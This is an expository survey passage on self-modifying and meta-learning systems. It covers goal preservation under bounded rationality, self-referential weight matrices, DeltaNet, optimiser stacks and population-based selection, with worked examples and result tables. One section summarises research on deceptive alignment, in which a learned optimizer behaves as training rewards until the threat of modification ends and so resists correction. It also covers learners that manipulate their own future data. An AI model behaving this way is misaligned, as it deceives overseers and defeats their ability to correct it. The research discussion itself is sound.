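No real system maximises perfectly, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that even an almost perfect agent can fail badly at keeping its goal. The paper uses the model of Everitt and colleagues but allows the agent's choices to fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε, measured in expected discounted score.

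Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum total reward of 10 is allowed to fall short of that maximum by ε = 0.01. It plans to act perfectly for 66 steps and then turn itself into a program that earns nothing. Measured from the start, the plan loses 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowance. By step 67, however, the same plan loses all 10 points still available.

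In general, a loss of δ at step t looks like only γ^(t−1) × δ from the start, where γ is the discount factor. The agent accepts the loss as long as this is no more than ε. At step t, the expected loss can therefore be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ).

The second term is the maximum total score, since the agent cannot lose more than that. The first term grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. If γ is 0.9, an agent with an allowance of 0.01 may adopt a successor with an allowance of about 0.0111, which may adopt one with an allowance of about 0.0123. Tětek and colleagues prove that some agents come within a factor of γ of the bound. The bound limits only the average loss over possible outcomes, so an agent may lose nearly everything as soon as a sufficiently improbable event occurs.

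The paper compares this with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. The table gives worst-case losses out of 10 points, with an error of 0.01 in each case:

| Source of error | Worst-case loss | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | ε / γ^(t−1), up to the maximum | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility function | 2ε / (1 − γ) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
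| Beliefs about the world | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong information causes a larger loss at first, but the loss never grows. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function picks successors that serve the same function, so the mistake stays the same size. Discounting the future too heavily also causes a loss that does not grow. An agent with several of these flaws can suffer the exponential loss if its choices are at all imperfect.

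These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can step in to correct it. The losses also matter only to people who care about the distant future more than the agent does. Someone who discounts as the agent does loses at most 0.01 in the example. But designers might use discounting only to make planning manageable, and still care about step 67 as much as step 1. In that case, preserving the goal requires either nearly perfect choices or outside correction.

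### Goals that training did not specify

All of these agents start with a goal that someone wrote down. A trained network has a training loss, but any goal it pursues has to come out of training and may differ from the loss.

Training rewards behaviour, so it rewards equally any objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training data, as with the red-seeking maze agent of Hubinger and colleagues.

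Training may also favour a substitute goal because it is simpler or faster to compute. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but a baby that stubs its toe reacts to the pain. The baby would need to know what genes are to work out how a sore toe affects its number of descendants, and the calculation would take far too long.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case, which they call deceptive alignment, that bears on goal preservation. Suppose a mesa-optimizer has an objective that extends beyond the next weight update, understands that training selects for a different one, and expects the threat of modification to end. It then has a reason to behave as training rewards until that point, because otherwise training would change its objective. In this case, a realistic agent's resistance to correction would protect a goal that nobody chose. Their paper reports no experiments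 on this, and the argument depends on training producing a system that searches and plans.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested the narrower question of whether an outer loop can lead a learner to influence its own future data when its loss does not reward this. For example, a news site that predicts clicks can improve its predictions by learning its readers' tastes or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. A learner trained only on its current prediction usually can't discover the second method, but an outer loop that compares results over time may find it.

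In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of 0. The best prediction for both is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second becomes exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number gives an average squared error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the second. The learner fails the test if it adopts this strategy.

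In the other test, the learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next reward by a full point. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, and constant defection earns −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it learns to cooperate.

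With ordinary training, the learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then slightly varies the copies' learning rates. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and shorter intervals made failure more common. A learner that found the trick by chance got better results and was more likely to be copied, although the formula for its own loss had not changed.

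To find the cause, the researchers replaced the population method with an outer loop that used gradients to increase total reward over each interval. The learner then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that the longer time horizon matters. But the population method caused failures even with one-step intervals. The researchers suspect that it also exploited a correlation between current cooperation and current reward, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, which raises its current reward. Q-learning, which has no outer loop, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because of a similar correlation. An outer loop can therefore reveal a hidden incentive, but so can an algorithm without one.

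The proposed remedy rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that the later benefit of one learner's actions goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the two small tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with 10 learners and one-step intervals. The remedy did not work in a simulated news site, where showing an article made a reader more interested in its topic and affected whether that type of reader came back. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved the predictions faster, but changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. The extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy; below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training.

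The two small tests show that an outer loop can change what a learner does while the inner loss stays the same, so predicting the learner's behaviour from the loss alone would have given the wrong answer. They do not show a mesa-optimizer, because the learners consisted of one or two adjustable numbers and could not search or represent an objective.

### Choosing a change and undergoing one

The greenhouse program and the chess agent each compare a proposed change with a goal and can reject the change. The theorems about proof and about utility functions describe the result of that comparison, and the bound from Tětek and colleagues describes the result when the comparison is slightly inaccurate.

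Neither a self-referential weight matrix nor the self-modifying memory in HOPE has a step for accepting or rejecting its own changes. The matrix applies every update it computes without listing alternatives or predicting how the changed matrix would perform, so no goal in the design can block an update. Everitt and colleagues exclude ordinary learning from their theory for a related reason. They do not count Q-learning as self-modification, even though its choices change as it learns, because one fixed function still maps everything the learner has seen to its next action. The same is true of a self-referential matrix if that function includes its starting weights and the form of its update.

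We therefore can't use Löb's theorem or the three-agent model to determine whether such a matrix will keep doing what training shaped it to do. We can't conclude from the hedonistic result that it will learn to set itself easy targets, or from the realistic result that it won't. The practical worry remains, however, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats an agent that simply learns for years, until it is much smarter than its past self, as raising the same problem of trust as an agent that builds a successor.

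The work on learned objectives applies to networks that change by formula, because it requires only that an outer loop shaped them. If training produced a search inside the matrix, that search could influence later updates through the keys, targets and learning rates it helped to compute, and goal preservation might then matter. Without such a search, any drift would depend on what the outer loop rewarded and how the formula behaves over streams longer than those used in training.

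## 2021–2025: The self-referential weight matrix

The modern self-referential weight matrix is derived from DeltaNet, a 2021 fast-weight network in which slow weights determine every write to the memory. The new matrix replaces those slow weights with the memory itself.

### DeltaNet and the delta rule

Most language models are Transformers, which keep a key and a value for every piece of text they have processed and compare each new query with all the keys. This store grows with the text. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that developers therefore have to set a maximum length, and the model loses whatever falls outside it. A linear Transformer instead adds the outer product of each key and value to a fixed-size matrix, so it can run for any number of steps.

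A fixed-size matrix returns stored values exactly only if their keys are orthogonal, and a 64-dimensional space can hold at most 64 such keys. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber tested this limit in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* by having networks read a list of random key-value pairs and then return the value for one key. A linear Transformer with 64-dimensional keys began to make errors at about 60 pairs. It also adds new values to old ones instead of replacing them.

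Their remedy was the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The network reads the matrix's current value for a key, subtracts it from the target, and writes a fraction of the difference. Suppose the matrix returns (3, 5) for the key (1, 0) and the target is (1, 1). The difference is (−2, −4). With a learning rate of 0.5, the write adds (−1, −2), and the matrix then returns (2, 3). With a rate of 1, the write would replace the old value completely, and the matrix would return (1, 1).

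DeltaNet is a linear Transformer that uses this rule. At step t it receives an input xₜ and computes:

(1) kₜ, vₜ, qₜ, βₜ = W_slow xₜ

(2) v̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(kₜ)

(3) Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ) (vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

(4) yₜ = Wₜ φ(qₜ)

In equation 1, the slow matrix turns the input into a key k, a target v, a query q and a single number β. Equation 2 reads the fast matrix with the key. Equation 3 is the delta rule, where ⊗ is the outer product. Equation 4 reads the updated matrix with the query to produce the layer's output y. The fast matrix starts as all zeros.

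The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which makes β usable as a learning rate. It maps 0 to 0.5. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. A common choice is softmax, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. For (ln 3, 0) the powers are 3 and 1, so softmax gives (0.75, 0.25). Multiplying a matrix by such a vector gives a weighted average of its columns. The normalisation matters for numerical stability, since Schlag and colleagues' language models diverged when keys and queries were left unnormalised.

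The delta rule helped in practice. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* compares the perplexity of networks with about 44 million weights on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The linear Transformer scored 38.3, DeltaNet 35.2 and an ordinary Transformer 34.1. The delta rule's advantage was far larger when Schlag and colleagues trained bigger networks to carry their memory from one stretch of text to the next without ever clearing it. DeltaNet reached 29.4, while the purely additive version broke down, with a perplexity above 260.

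DeltaNet was slow to train because its updates ran one after another. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed the updates in parallel across the sequence. They scaled DeltaNet to language models of moderate size, where it did well against other recent networks with a fixed-size memory.

### Programming the programmer

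Everything DeltaNet writes depends on W_slow, which never changes after training. If the data require a different way of writing, with other keys or a higher learning rate, the network cannot switch to it.

In 2021, Irie, Schlag, Csordás and Schmidhuber suggested making the slow weights fast as well. In their DeltaDelta Net, a further programmer applies delta-rule updates to the weights that DeltaNet keeps frozen, so the network could in principle change how it writes to its fast weights in response to its input. In a preliminary trial within the Wikipedia comparison, its test perplexity was 35.2, the same as DeltaNet's, although it had 0.6 million more weights.

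The added programmer's weights stay frozen after training, and so would those of any further programmer. Irie and colleagues therefore merged the whole hierarchy into one matrix in 2022.

### One matrix in every role

The self-referential weight matrix, or SRWM, replaces DeltaNet's four equations with these:

(5) yₜ, kₜ, qₜ, βₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(xₜ)

(6) v̄ₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(kₜ)

(7) vₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(qₜ)

(8) Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ) (vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

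The self-referential weight matrix has no W_slow. Separate groups of its rows produce the output, the key and the query, and one row produces β. For an input of two numbers and an output of one, the matrix has 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 rows and two columns.

The key selects the part of the matrix to change. Equation 6 computes the matrix's current response to the key, and equation 7 computes its current response to the query, which serves as the target. The update moves the response to the key towards that target, by an amount set by the learning rate σ(β). Both responses cover all six rows, including those that compute the next key, query and learning rate, so equation 8 changes the update rule along with the output.

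DeltaNet computes its target from the input with weights that stay fixed after training. The SRWM computes its target with the same matrix it updates. An update can only move the matrix's response to the key, v̄, toward its response to the query, v. If the key and the query are equal, v and v̄ are equal too, and the matrix doesn't change, however high the learning rate.

As in the 1993 network, gradient descent trains only the starting weights, here the matrix W₀. After training, W₀ stays fixed, and equations 5 to 8 determine every later matrix from W₀ and the input.

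Irie and colleagues added four learning rates, one each for the rows of the matrix that produce the output, the key, the query and the learning rates themselves. They also split the layer into heads, smaller matrices that each handle a slice of the input. The rest of the network is ordinary. Its image-encoding layers and the feedforward blocks between the SRWM layers have weights that stay fixed while the network runs.

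### Three updates by hand

A six-row matrix with one learning rate is small enough to follow with a pencil. Let φ be softmax and let the input be x = (ln 3, 0), so that φ(x) = (0.75, 0.25). The starting matrix is:

| Row | Produces | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Key, first number | ln 3 | ln 3 |
| 3 | Key, second number | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Query, first number | 0 | 0 |
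| 5 | Query, second number | ln 3 | ln 3 |
| 6 | β | −2 | 6 |

The first step goes as follows:

1. Multiply the matrix by (0.75, 0.25). The output is 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75. The key is (ln 3, 0) and the query is (0, ln 3). The last row gives β = −2 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 = 0, so the learning rate is σ(0) = 0.5.
2. Apply softmax to get φ(k) = (0.75, 0.25) and φ(q) = (0.25, 0.75).
3. Read the matrix with φ(k). The output row returns 0.75 and the last row returns 0.
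4. Read it with φ(q) to get the targets. The output row returns 0.25 and the last row returns −2 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.75 = 4.
5. Subtract and multiply by the learning rate. For the output row, 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.25. For the last row, 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2.
6. Multiply each result by φ(k) and add it to its row. The output row changes by (−0.1875, −0.0625) to (0.8125, −0.0625). The last row changes by (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 6.5).

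The key and query rows stay the same only because I chose equal entries in each of them.

A row with equal entries returns the same value for any weights that add up to 1, so its response to the key already equals its target. If the entries were unequal, these rows would change too, and the second key would differ from the first.

Now show the matrix the same input again, and then a third time:

| Showing | Output | Target for the output row | β | Learning rate |
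|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.594 | 0.156 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.381 | 0.029 | 2.95 | 0.95 |

DeltaNet's rate would be the same each time, but here it nearly doubles, because the first update raised the row that produces it.

The output does not settle because each update also changes its target. φ(k) and φ(q) overlap, so part of what the matrix writes under the key also appears when it reads with the query. The first update lowers the output by 0.156 and the target by 0.094. The calculation uses no correct answer. If a task has labels, the matrix receives them only as part of the input x, and training has to find a W₀ that uses them.

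### Images, a change of task and six games

Irie and colleagues first tested whether such updates are useful. They built short classification problems by picking five image classes at random, showing the network one or five labelled examples of each, and then having it label a new image. The images came from Omniglot, from Mini-ImageNet, which holds 100 classes of colour photographs, and from FC100, a similar set of small photographs. The labels were shuffled for every problem, so the network had to learn the five classes from the stream.

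They then made the task change midway. The network classified up to 75 images from one collection, receiving the right label for each image one step later, and went on without warning to images from the other. These are the test accuracies:

| Test | DeltaNet | SRWM |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
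| FC100, five examples per class | 43.2% | 44.5% |
| Omniglot first, then Mini-ImageNet: Omniglot part | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Omniglot first, then Mini-ImageNet: Mini-ImageNet part | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet first, then Omniglot: Mini-ImageNet part | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| Mini-ImageNet first, then Omniglot: Omniglot part | 92.2% | 92.9% |

The two designs perform about equally on single tasks, which Irie and colleagues count as a success because one matrix replaced two. On Mini-ImageNet, the SRWM network had fewer weights, 3.6 million against 5.5 million. Methods designed for few-shot classification did better. HyperTransformer, for example, reached 53.8% accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 67.1% with five.

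Irie and colleagues stress the SRWM's 53.3% against 50.4% after the switch to Mini-ImageNet, which they take as evidence of rapid adaptation. That reading is doubtful because the SRWM leads by almost the same margin when Mini-ImageNet comes first, before any switch. Only the Omniglot results, where the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.7 points, fit the idea that the SRWM benefits from adjusting its own update rule between tasks. The paper gives no error margins for the switching test.

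Training was also unreliable. In many runs on the switching task, both designs got stuck guessing a label that had not come up yet whenever a new class appeared, and never learned to use the feedback. Large batches were crucial. In the single-task tests, some runs stayed at chance accuracy (20%) throughout training, depending only on the random starting values.

The third experiment used ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates, so that researchers can test an agent on levels it has never seen. One agent learned six games together (Bigfish, Fruitbot, Leaper, Maze, Plunder and Starpilot) over 300 million steps on 200 levels of each. Irie and colleagues then scored it on 600 new levels of each game, and repeated the training three times. None of the six games requires an agent to remember anything, so a benefit from self-change should not just be a benefit from having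 a memory. The scores below combine all six games on a common scale, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 (2.6) | 16.4 (1.6) |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 28.3 (1.4) | 15.7 (1.6) |
| SRWM with self-change switched off | 27.0 (1.8) | 15.3 (1.9) |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 (1.6) | 18.6 (1.7) |
| SRWM | 34.6 (1.8) | 20.0 (1.8) |
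| SRWM, reset every 50 steps | 28.5 (1.2) | 16.1 (2.2) |

On new levels, the SRWM scored 4.7 points higher than the same network without self-modification. DeltaNet, whose update rule is frozen, scored 3.3 points higher than that network, so the self-referential part added 1.4 points, which is less than one standard deviation. On the training levels, DeltaNet was slightly ahead of the SRWM. Most of the SRWM's improvement came from Bigfish, where it scored 9.0 on new levels against 4.7 without self-modification, and Starpilot, where it scored 54.6 against 49.6. It did slightly worse than DeltaNet in Leaper and Plunder. It was also slower, at about 1,700 game steps per second against DeltaNet's 2,300.

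The last row of the table shows that the changes need time to build up. In the main experiment, the matrix kept changing throughout each game. Irie and colleagues had worried that this might make it unstable, so they also trained an agent that reset the matrix to W₀ every 50 steps. That agent lost nearly all of its advantage. Training also traced the effects of an update over at most 50 steps, so the full SRWM agent benefited from changes that lasted much longer than the period over which gradient descent could take their effects into account.

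In a smaller trial, Irie and colleagues kept DeltaNet's fast matrix and replaced only its slow weights with an SRWM. This gives a DeltaDelta Net whose programmer also programs itself. They tested it on four games where the agent sees only a small patch of its surroundings and does need a memory. The new network scored 59.0 on the training levels against DeltaNet's 51.8, but on new levels the two were almost equal, at 38.5 and 38.0.

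It remained unclear what changes the matrix had learned to make to itself. In the games, all four learning rates varied with the input but stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, out of a possible range of 0 to 1. Irie and colleagues found it difficult to conclude anything more from the rates, and point out that an update's effect also depends on the key and the query. The narrow range suggests that if the matrix was adapting how it learned, it did so mainly through what it wrote and where, but nobody has tested this.

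The experiments measured accuracy and game scores, but not whether the matrix got better at improving itself. Irie and colleagues left the design of such tests to later work. They add that this work may have to deal with common weaknesses of neural networks, such as poor results on sequences longer than those in training, and with the lack of a guarantee that the matrix's changes to itself preserve the training objective.

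### Training a matrix to remember old tasks

The switching test did not check whether the network could still classify Omniglot characters after it switched to photographs. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) found that it generally can't. A network that learns from its input stream forgets in much the same way as one that learns by gradient descent, unless training specifically rewards it for remembering.

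They trained networks with SRWM layers on pairs of tasks. The network read 75 labelled images from task A and then 75 from task B. The outer loss was the sum of three errors:

1. the error on a new image from task A, measured straight after task A;
2. the error on a new image from task B, measured after both tasks;
3. the error on a new image from task A, also measured after both tasks.

Each error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If those probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the errors are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. With five possible labels, random guessing would also give 0.2, so this network has forgotten task A completely. The third error makes up most of the total loss of 2.53, and training will change the network mainly to reduce it. Without the third error, the loss would be 0.92 and would not penalize the forgetting.

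Networks trained without the third error fell to about 20% accuracy on the first task after learning the second, whereas networks trained with it kept most of what they had learned. The training curves show that error on earlier tasks rose as the networks got better at learning new tasks from the stream, which is why the term is necessary. Gradient descent apparently produces a learning method that overwrites old knowledge more easily than one that protects it.

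The learned method worked on some image collections not used in training. After learning handwritten digits and then CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained with the third error classified the digits with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for a network trained without it. Learning CIFAR-10 had raised the first network's accuracy on the digits from 75.4% to 81.5%.

Irie and colleagues also used Split-MNIST, a standard test of forgetting that presents the ten digits as five successive pairs. In the harder setting, the network must then identify which of the ten digits an image shows. None of the methods compared could store old images and review them. Ordinary gradient descent scored 19.5%, because it remembers only the last pair, and the best rival method scored 79.0%. The SRWM network, after further training on sequences of five Omniglot tasks, reached 84.3%. The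 comparison slightly favors the SRWM network, because the researchers used held-out digit images to choose which version of it to keep. In the easier setting, where the network only has to identify whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, choosing this way gave 84.3%, while choosing with CIFAR-10 photographs gave 75.2%.

Performance fell in several ways when conditions moved away from those in training. The first was the number of tasks. The table shows accuracy at the end of a sequence of four tasks, for networks trained on sequences of two or three:

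| Task, in the order shown | Two tasks, no retention term | Two tasks, with retention term | Three tasks, with retention term | Three-task network, given this task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | 24.6% | 64.3% | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 20.6% | 47.5% | 49.2% | 55.3% |
| Digits 5–9 | 38.5% | 32.7% | 45.4% | 76.1% |
| Clothing | 36.1% | 31.2% | 30.1% | 59.2% |
| Average | 30.0% | 43.9% | 50.9% | 70.1% |

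The networks trained to remember retained the first task well but hardly learned the last one. Their accuracy on clothing was about 30%, not far above guessing and lower than that of the network with no retention term. Protecting old knowledge therefore impaired new learning. On longer sequences of Omniglot tasks with two classes each, accuracy was 92.3% after five tasks, 82.0% after ten and 67.6% after twenty, compared with 50% for guessing.

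More examples could also lower accuracy. A network trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% on the harder version of Split-MNIST when it received five examples of each digit, but 65.5% when it received fifteen. A hand-designed learning method would normally improve with more examples, but this network's learned method had become fitted to the number it was trained with.

Specialising in one kind of image made the network worse on others. Further training on Omniglot alone, with digits used to choose the final version, raised accuracy on the easier Split-MNIST from 72.2% to 84.3% but lowered it from 65.3% to 55.8% on the equivalent test with CIFAR-10 photographs.

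Finally, Irie and colleagues put SRWM layers on top of a large, frozen, existing image network pre-trained on ImageNet. The combination scored 68.3% and 61.5% on simplified versions of two harder benchmarks. The leading methods, which adapt such pre-trained networks by learning small additional inputs, score between 81% and 88% on the full versions. The network did badly on some tasks even in isolation, so forgetting was only part of the problem. They conclude that the outer loop needs far more varied data.

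That would take a lot of computation under their scheme, because the outer loss contains an error for every task so far at every stage, which makes three terms for two tasks, six for three and fifteen for five. The researchers think many of these terms might be left out. They also suggest that large language models may be trained in a similar way without anyone designing it, since remembering what came much earlier sometimes lowers a model's loss on long, varied texts.

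Only the outer loss requires retention, and nothing enforces it once the network is running. The researchers plotted the weights as they changed to find out how the trained matrices avoid such damage, but found the learned method very hard to interpret. Even their small network, with two SRWM layers, 16 heads per layer and four groups of rows per head, has 128 matrices to follow over time.

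## 2021–2026: Stacked optimisers, and selection in place of an outer trainer

A self-referential weight matrix changes itself while it runs, but its starting weights come from an outer loop that people designed and tuned. Some researchers have tried to hand parts of that outer loop to the learner. One approach stacks optimisers so that each tunes the one below it. Another replaces the outer gradient with selection, running many versions of the learner and favouring those that score well.

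### A step size for the step size

An optimiser turns gradients into weight changes. Its most important setting is the step size, or learning rate, which people usually find by trial and error. In *Gradient Descent*, Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022) used a second optimiser to adjust the step size during training.

In the network with a single weight w, an outer step with a learning rate of 0.0002 raised the step size from 0.05 to about 0.081, and training then restarted from w = 1. The second optimiser makes the same adjustment without restarting. The first step takes w from 1 to 1.8, and the gradient changes from −16 to −9.6. The gradient has the same sign at both points, so the step was too short. The product of the two gradients, 153.6, is the rate at which the loss would have fallen with a larger step size. The new step size then takes w from 1.8 to 2.57, and the loss falls to 0.72.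 With the old step size, w would have reached 2.28 and the loss would have been 2.07.

If the first step had overshot, the gradients would have had opposite signs, so their product would have been negative and the step size would have shrunk.

The 0.0002 is also a guess, so a third optimiser can adjust it. After the second step, the loss falls at a rate of about 5,000 as the 0.0002 increases. A third optimiser with a step size of 0.00000001 would therefore raise the 0.0002 to about 0.00025. More optimisers can be added in the same way, but somebody has to choose the last optimiser's step size.

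Earlier researchers derived by hand the rule that multiplies the two gradients. Deriving such rules is laborious for Adam, a widely used optimiser with several settings, and impractical for a whole stack. Chandra and colleagues get every gradient the stack needs from the backward pass that training already requires. The backward pass normally stops tracing the error at the current weights. They let it continue to the step size that produced those weights and on up the stack, then stop it there so that it does not lengthen with every training step.

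A small network that reads handwritten digits had an error of 8.99% with a fixed step size of 0.01, and 4.81% when a second optimiser tuned the step size. An image network learned to shrink its step size over time on a schedule much like one that experts had designed. The second optimiser brought no gain for a small text model whose step size an expert had already chosen well (a perplexity of 5.41 against 5.27, within the spread between runs).

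A taller stack mainly helps by reducing the damage from a poorly chosen initial step size. In an earlier version of the paper, *Gradient Descent* (2019), the researchers gave every optimiser in the stack the same initial step size. Each added optimiser allowed that step size to be about ten times smaller without hurting the result, though the benefit levelled off after five or six. In the 2022 version, they retrained a large image network on new pictures. With an initial step size of 0.000001, ordinary training left an error of 91.5%, while adding one optimiser reduced it to 11%. Each further optimiser adds only 1–2% to the running time, and in the earlier version running time grew linearly for stacks of up to 50.

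Stacking optimisers protects mainly against step sizes that are too small, because one that is far too large makes the weights blow up before the optimisers above can correct it. With networks bigger than the digit reader, the researchers also had to start each optimiser with a smaller step size than the one below it, or training diverged.

Every optimiser in the stack reduces the same training loss, so adding more optimisers does not change the objective. Each one adjusts its setting based only on the effect on the next loss, and the step size that helps most now may not be the best one for the whole run. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work that found this short-term bias in a related method. The learner can change every step size except the last, but it cannot change the loss or the form of any optimiser.

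### Optimisers that train one another

In Chandra's stack, people still wrote the formula that each optimiser follows. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in gradients and puts out weight changes. Researchers usually train that network with Adam, so a hand-written optimiser returns one step further out. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed it there too, with three nested processes:

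- A learned optimiser trains ordinary networks on many different tasks, such as classifying images and modelling text.
- Another learned optimiser, or the same one, adjusts the first optimiser's weights so that it trains those networks better.
- Population-based training, the copying scheme that Krueger and colleagues studied, decides which optimisers survive and which of them does the adjusting.

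The researchers began with ten optimisers whose weights were random. About every three hours, their program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights, along with the optimiser that had been training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer at random. Occasionally it also changed the number of training steps it traced the error back through, within a range of 200 to 800.

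A loop like this could easily fail, because a bad optimiser that trains itself may get steadily worse. Early on, the optimisers either diverged or learned very slowly. After several days, they matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, because better optimisers were doing the training, and finally beat Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task. The run took ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

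Metz and colleagues say the population both speeds up and stabilises training. This makes sense, since an optimiser that ruins itself loses its next comparison, and the program replaces it with a copy of a better one. But they support the stability claim by citing earlier work on population-based training, and they report no run without a population. They also compare the optimisers with Adam on the kinds of task the optimisers had trained on, so the comparison does not show how they would do on unfamiliar ones.

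The hand-written optimiser is gone, but the middle process still follows a gradient. The optimisers cannot change the 100 tasks, how the program scores them, or the rule for copying the winner.

### Run time as the reward

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, drop the outer gradient as well. They first argue that a large enough network with memory and frozen weights can imitate any self-referential network, because it can hold that network's weights in its memory and compute their updates there. Self-reference therefore does not let a network represent anything new when gradient descent sets the starting values, although one kind of network may be easier to train than the other.

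Without an outer trainer, any weight that the network cannot alter would keep its random starting value permanently. A self-referential network avoids this problem because it can change all of its weights.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber used a version of the self-referential weight matrix with three layers of 32 units. In place of softmax it uses tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network also applies tanh to the target and to the current response before subtracting them, so no single update can move a weight by more than 2. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, has four steps:

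1. Put one network with random weights into a pool.
2. Draw a network from the pool, with better odds for those that have earned more reward per step.
3. Run it on the task for 1,000 steps. It changes its own weights throughout, and it can receive its rewards as part of its input.
4. Add the changed network to the pool with its own record, and go back to step 2.

No outside rule changes any weight. To save storage, the program sorts the pool into 100 performance bands and keeps only the 100 most recent networks in each. It draws exponentially more often from the better bands. A network that damages itself wastes only one run, because its earlier version stays in the pool for a while and can be drawn again. The success-story algorithm follows a single history, so it has to undo bad changes. The update equations contain no randomness, so two copies of a network diverge only through chance in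 their actions and in the environment.

They ran three tests. In the easiest, a network chose between two slot-machine arms, one of which always paid 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-change and selection, it always chose the paying arm. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did just as well. In the second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-changing networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. In the last test, the two arms swapped payments at random intervals, and only networks that received their rewards as input switched arms in response.

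Kirsch and Schmidhuber infer from the pole test that selection favoured good ways of changing as well as good behaviour. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that changes that depend on what the network has just seen may be better than blind noise from the start, without improving over time. The researchers did not try freezing the parts of the matrix that produce keys, queries and learning rates, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. They call their evaluation minimal.

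They also leave open whether their method works without an outer optimiser, as they claim in the title, or is itself a very simple one. People still chose the reward, the 1,000-step runs, the form of the update and the rule for allocating run time. The network can influence its run time only through its score.

### Why more than one version must survive

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, proved in a toy model that selecting learners by their current performance can also favour those that will improve faster later, provided more than one parent survives each round.

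Each individual in the model is a short list of numbers, the first of which is its fitness. In every generation, each number grows by the value of the next one plus random noise, except the last, which receives only noise. The second number is therefore the speed at which fitness grows, and the third is the speed at which that speed grows.

Ignoring the noise, two individuals A, with (10, 1, 0), and B, with (10, 1, 3), become (11, 1, 0) and (11, 4, 3) after one generation. Their fitness is still equal, so selection favours neither. After two generations, A has a fitness of 12 and B has 15. If only one parent survives each round, chance decides between A and B before B's advantage shows. With two survivors, B can stay in the population long enough to win. Lu and colleagues proved in general that selection favours numbers far down the list only if it keeps at least two parents.

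In simulations that kept two parents out of 2,048, fitness grew roughly as tⁿ over t generations, where n is the count of extra numbers. With a single parent, the extra numbers made almost no difference. Fitness grew exponentially in a self-referential version, where the last number adds itself to itself. The researchers warn that this exact form of self-reference probably suits few real problems.

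When the goal was to follow a moving target, longer lists did not always help. Here fitness was the closeness of the first number to a function of time, and the table gives the average error:

| Function to predict | No extra numbers | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | not given | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| t² | 13,000,000 | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin(t) | 0.066 | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
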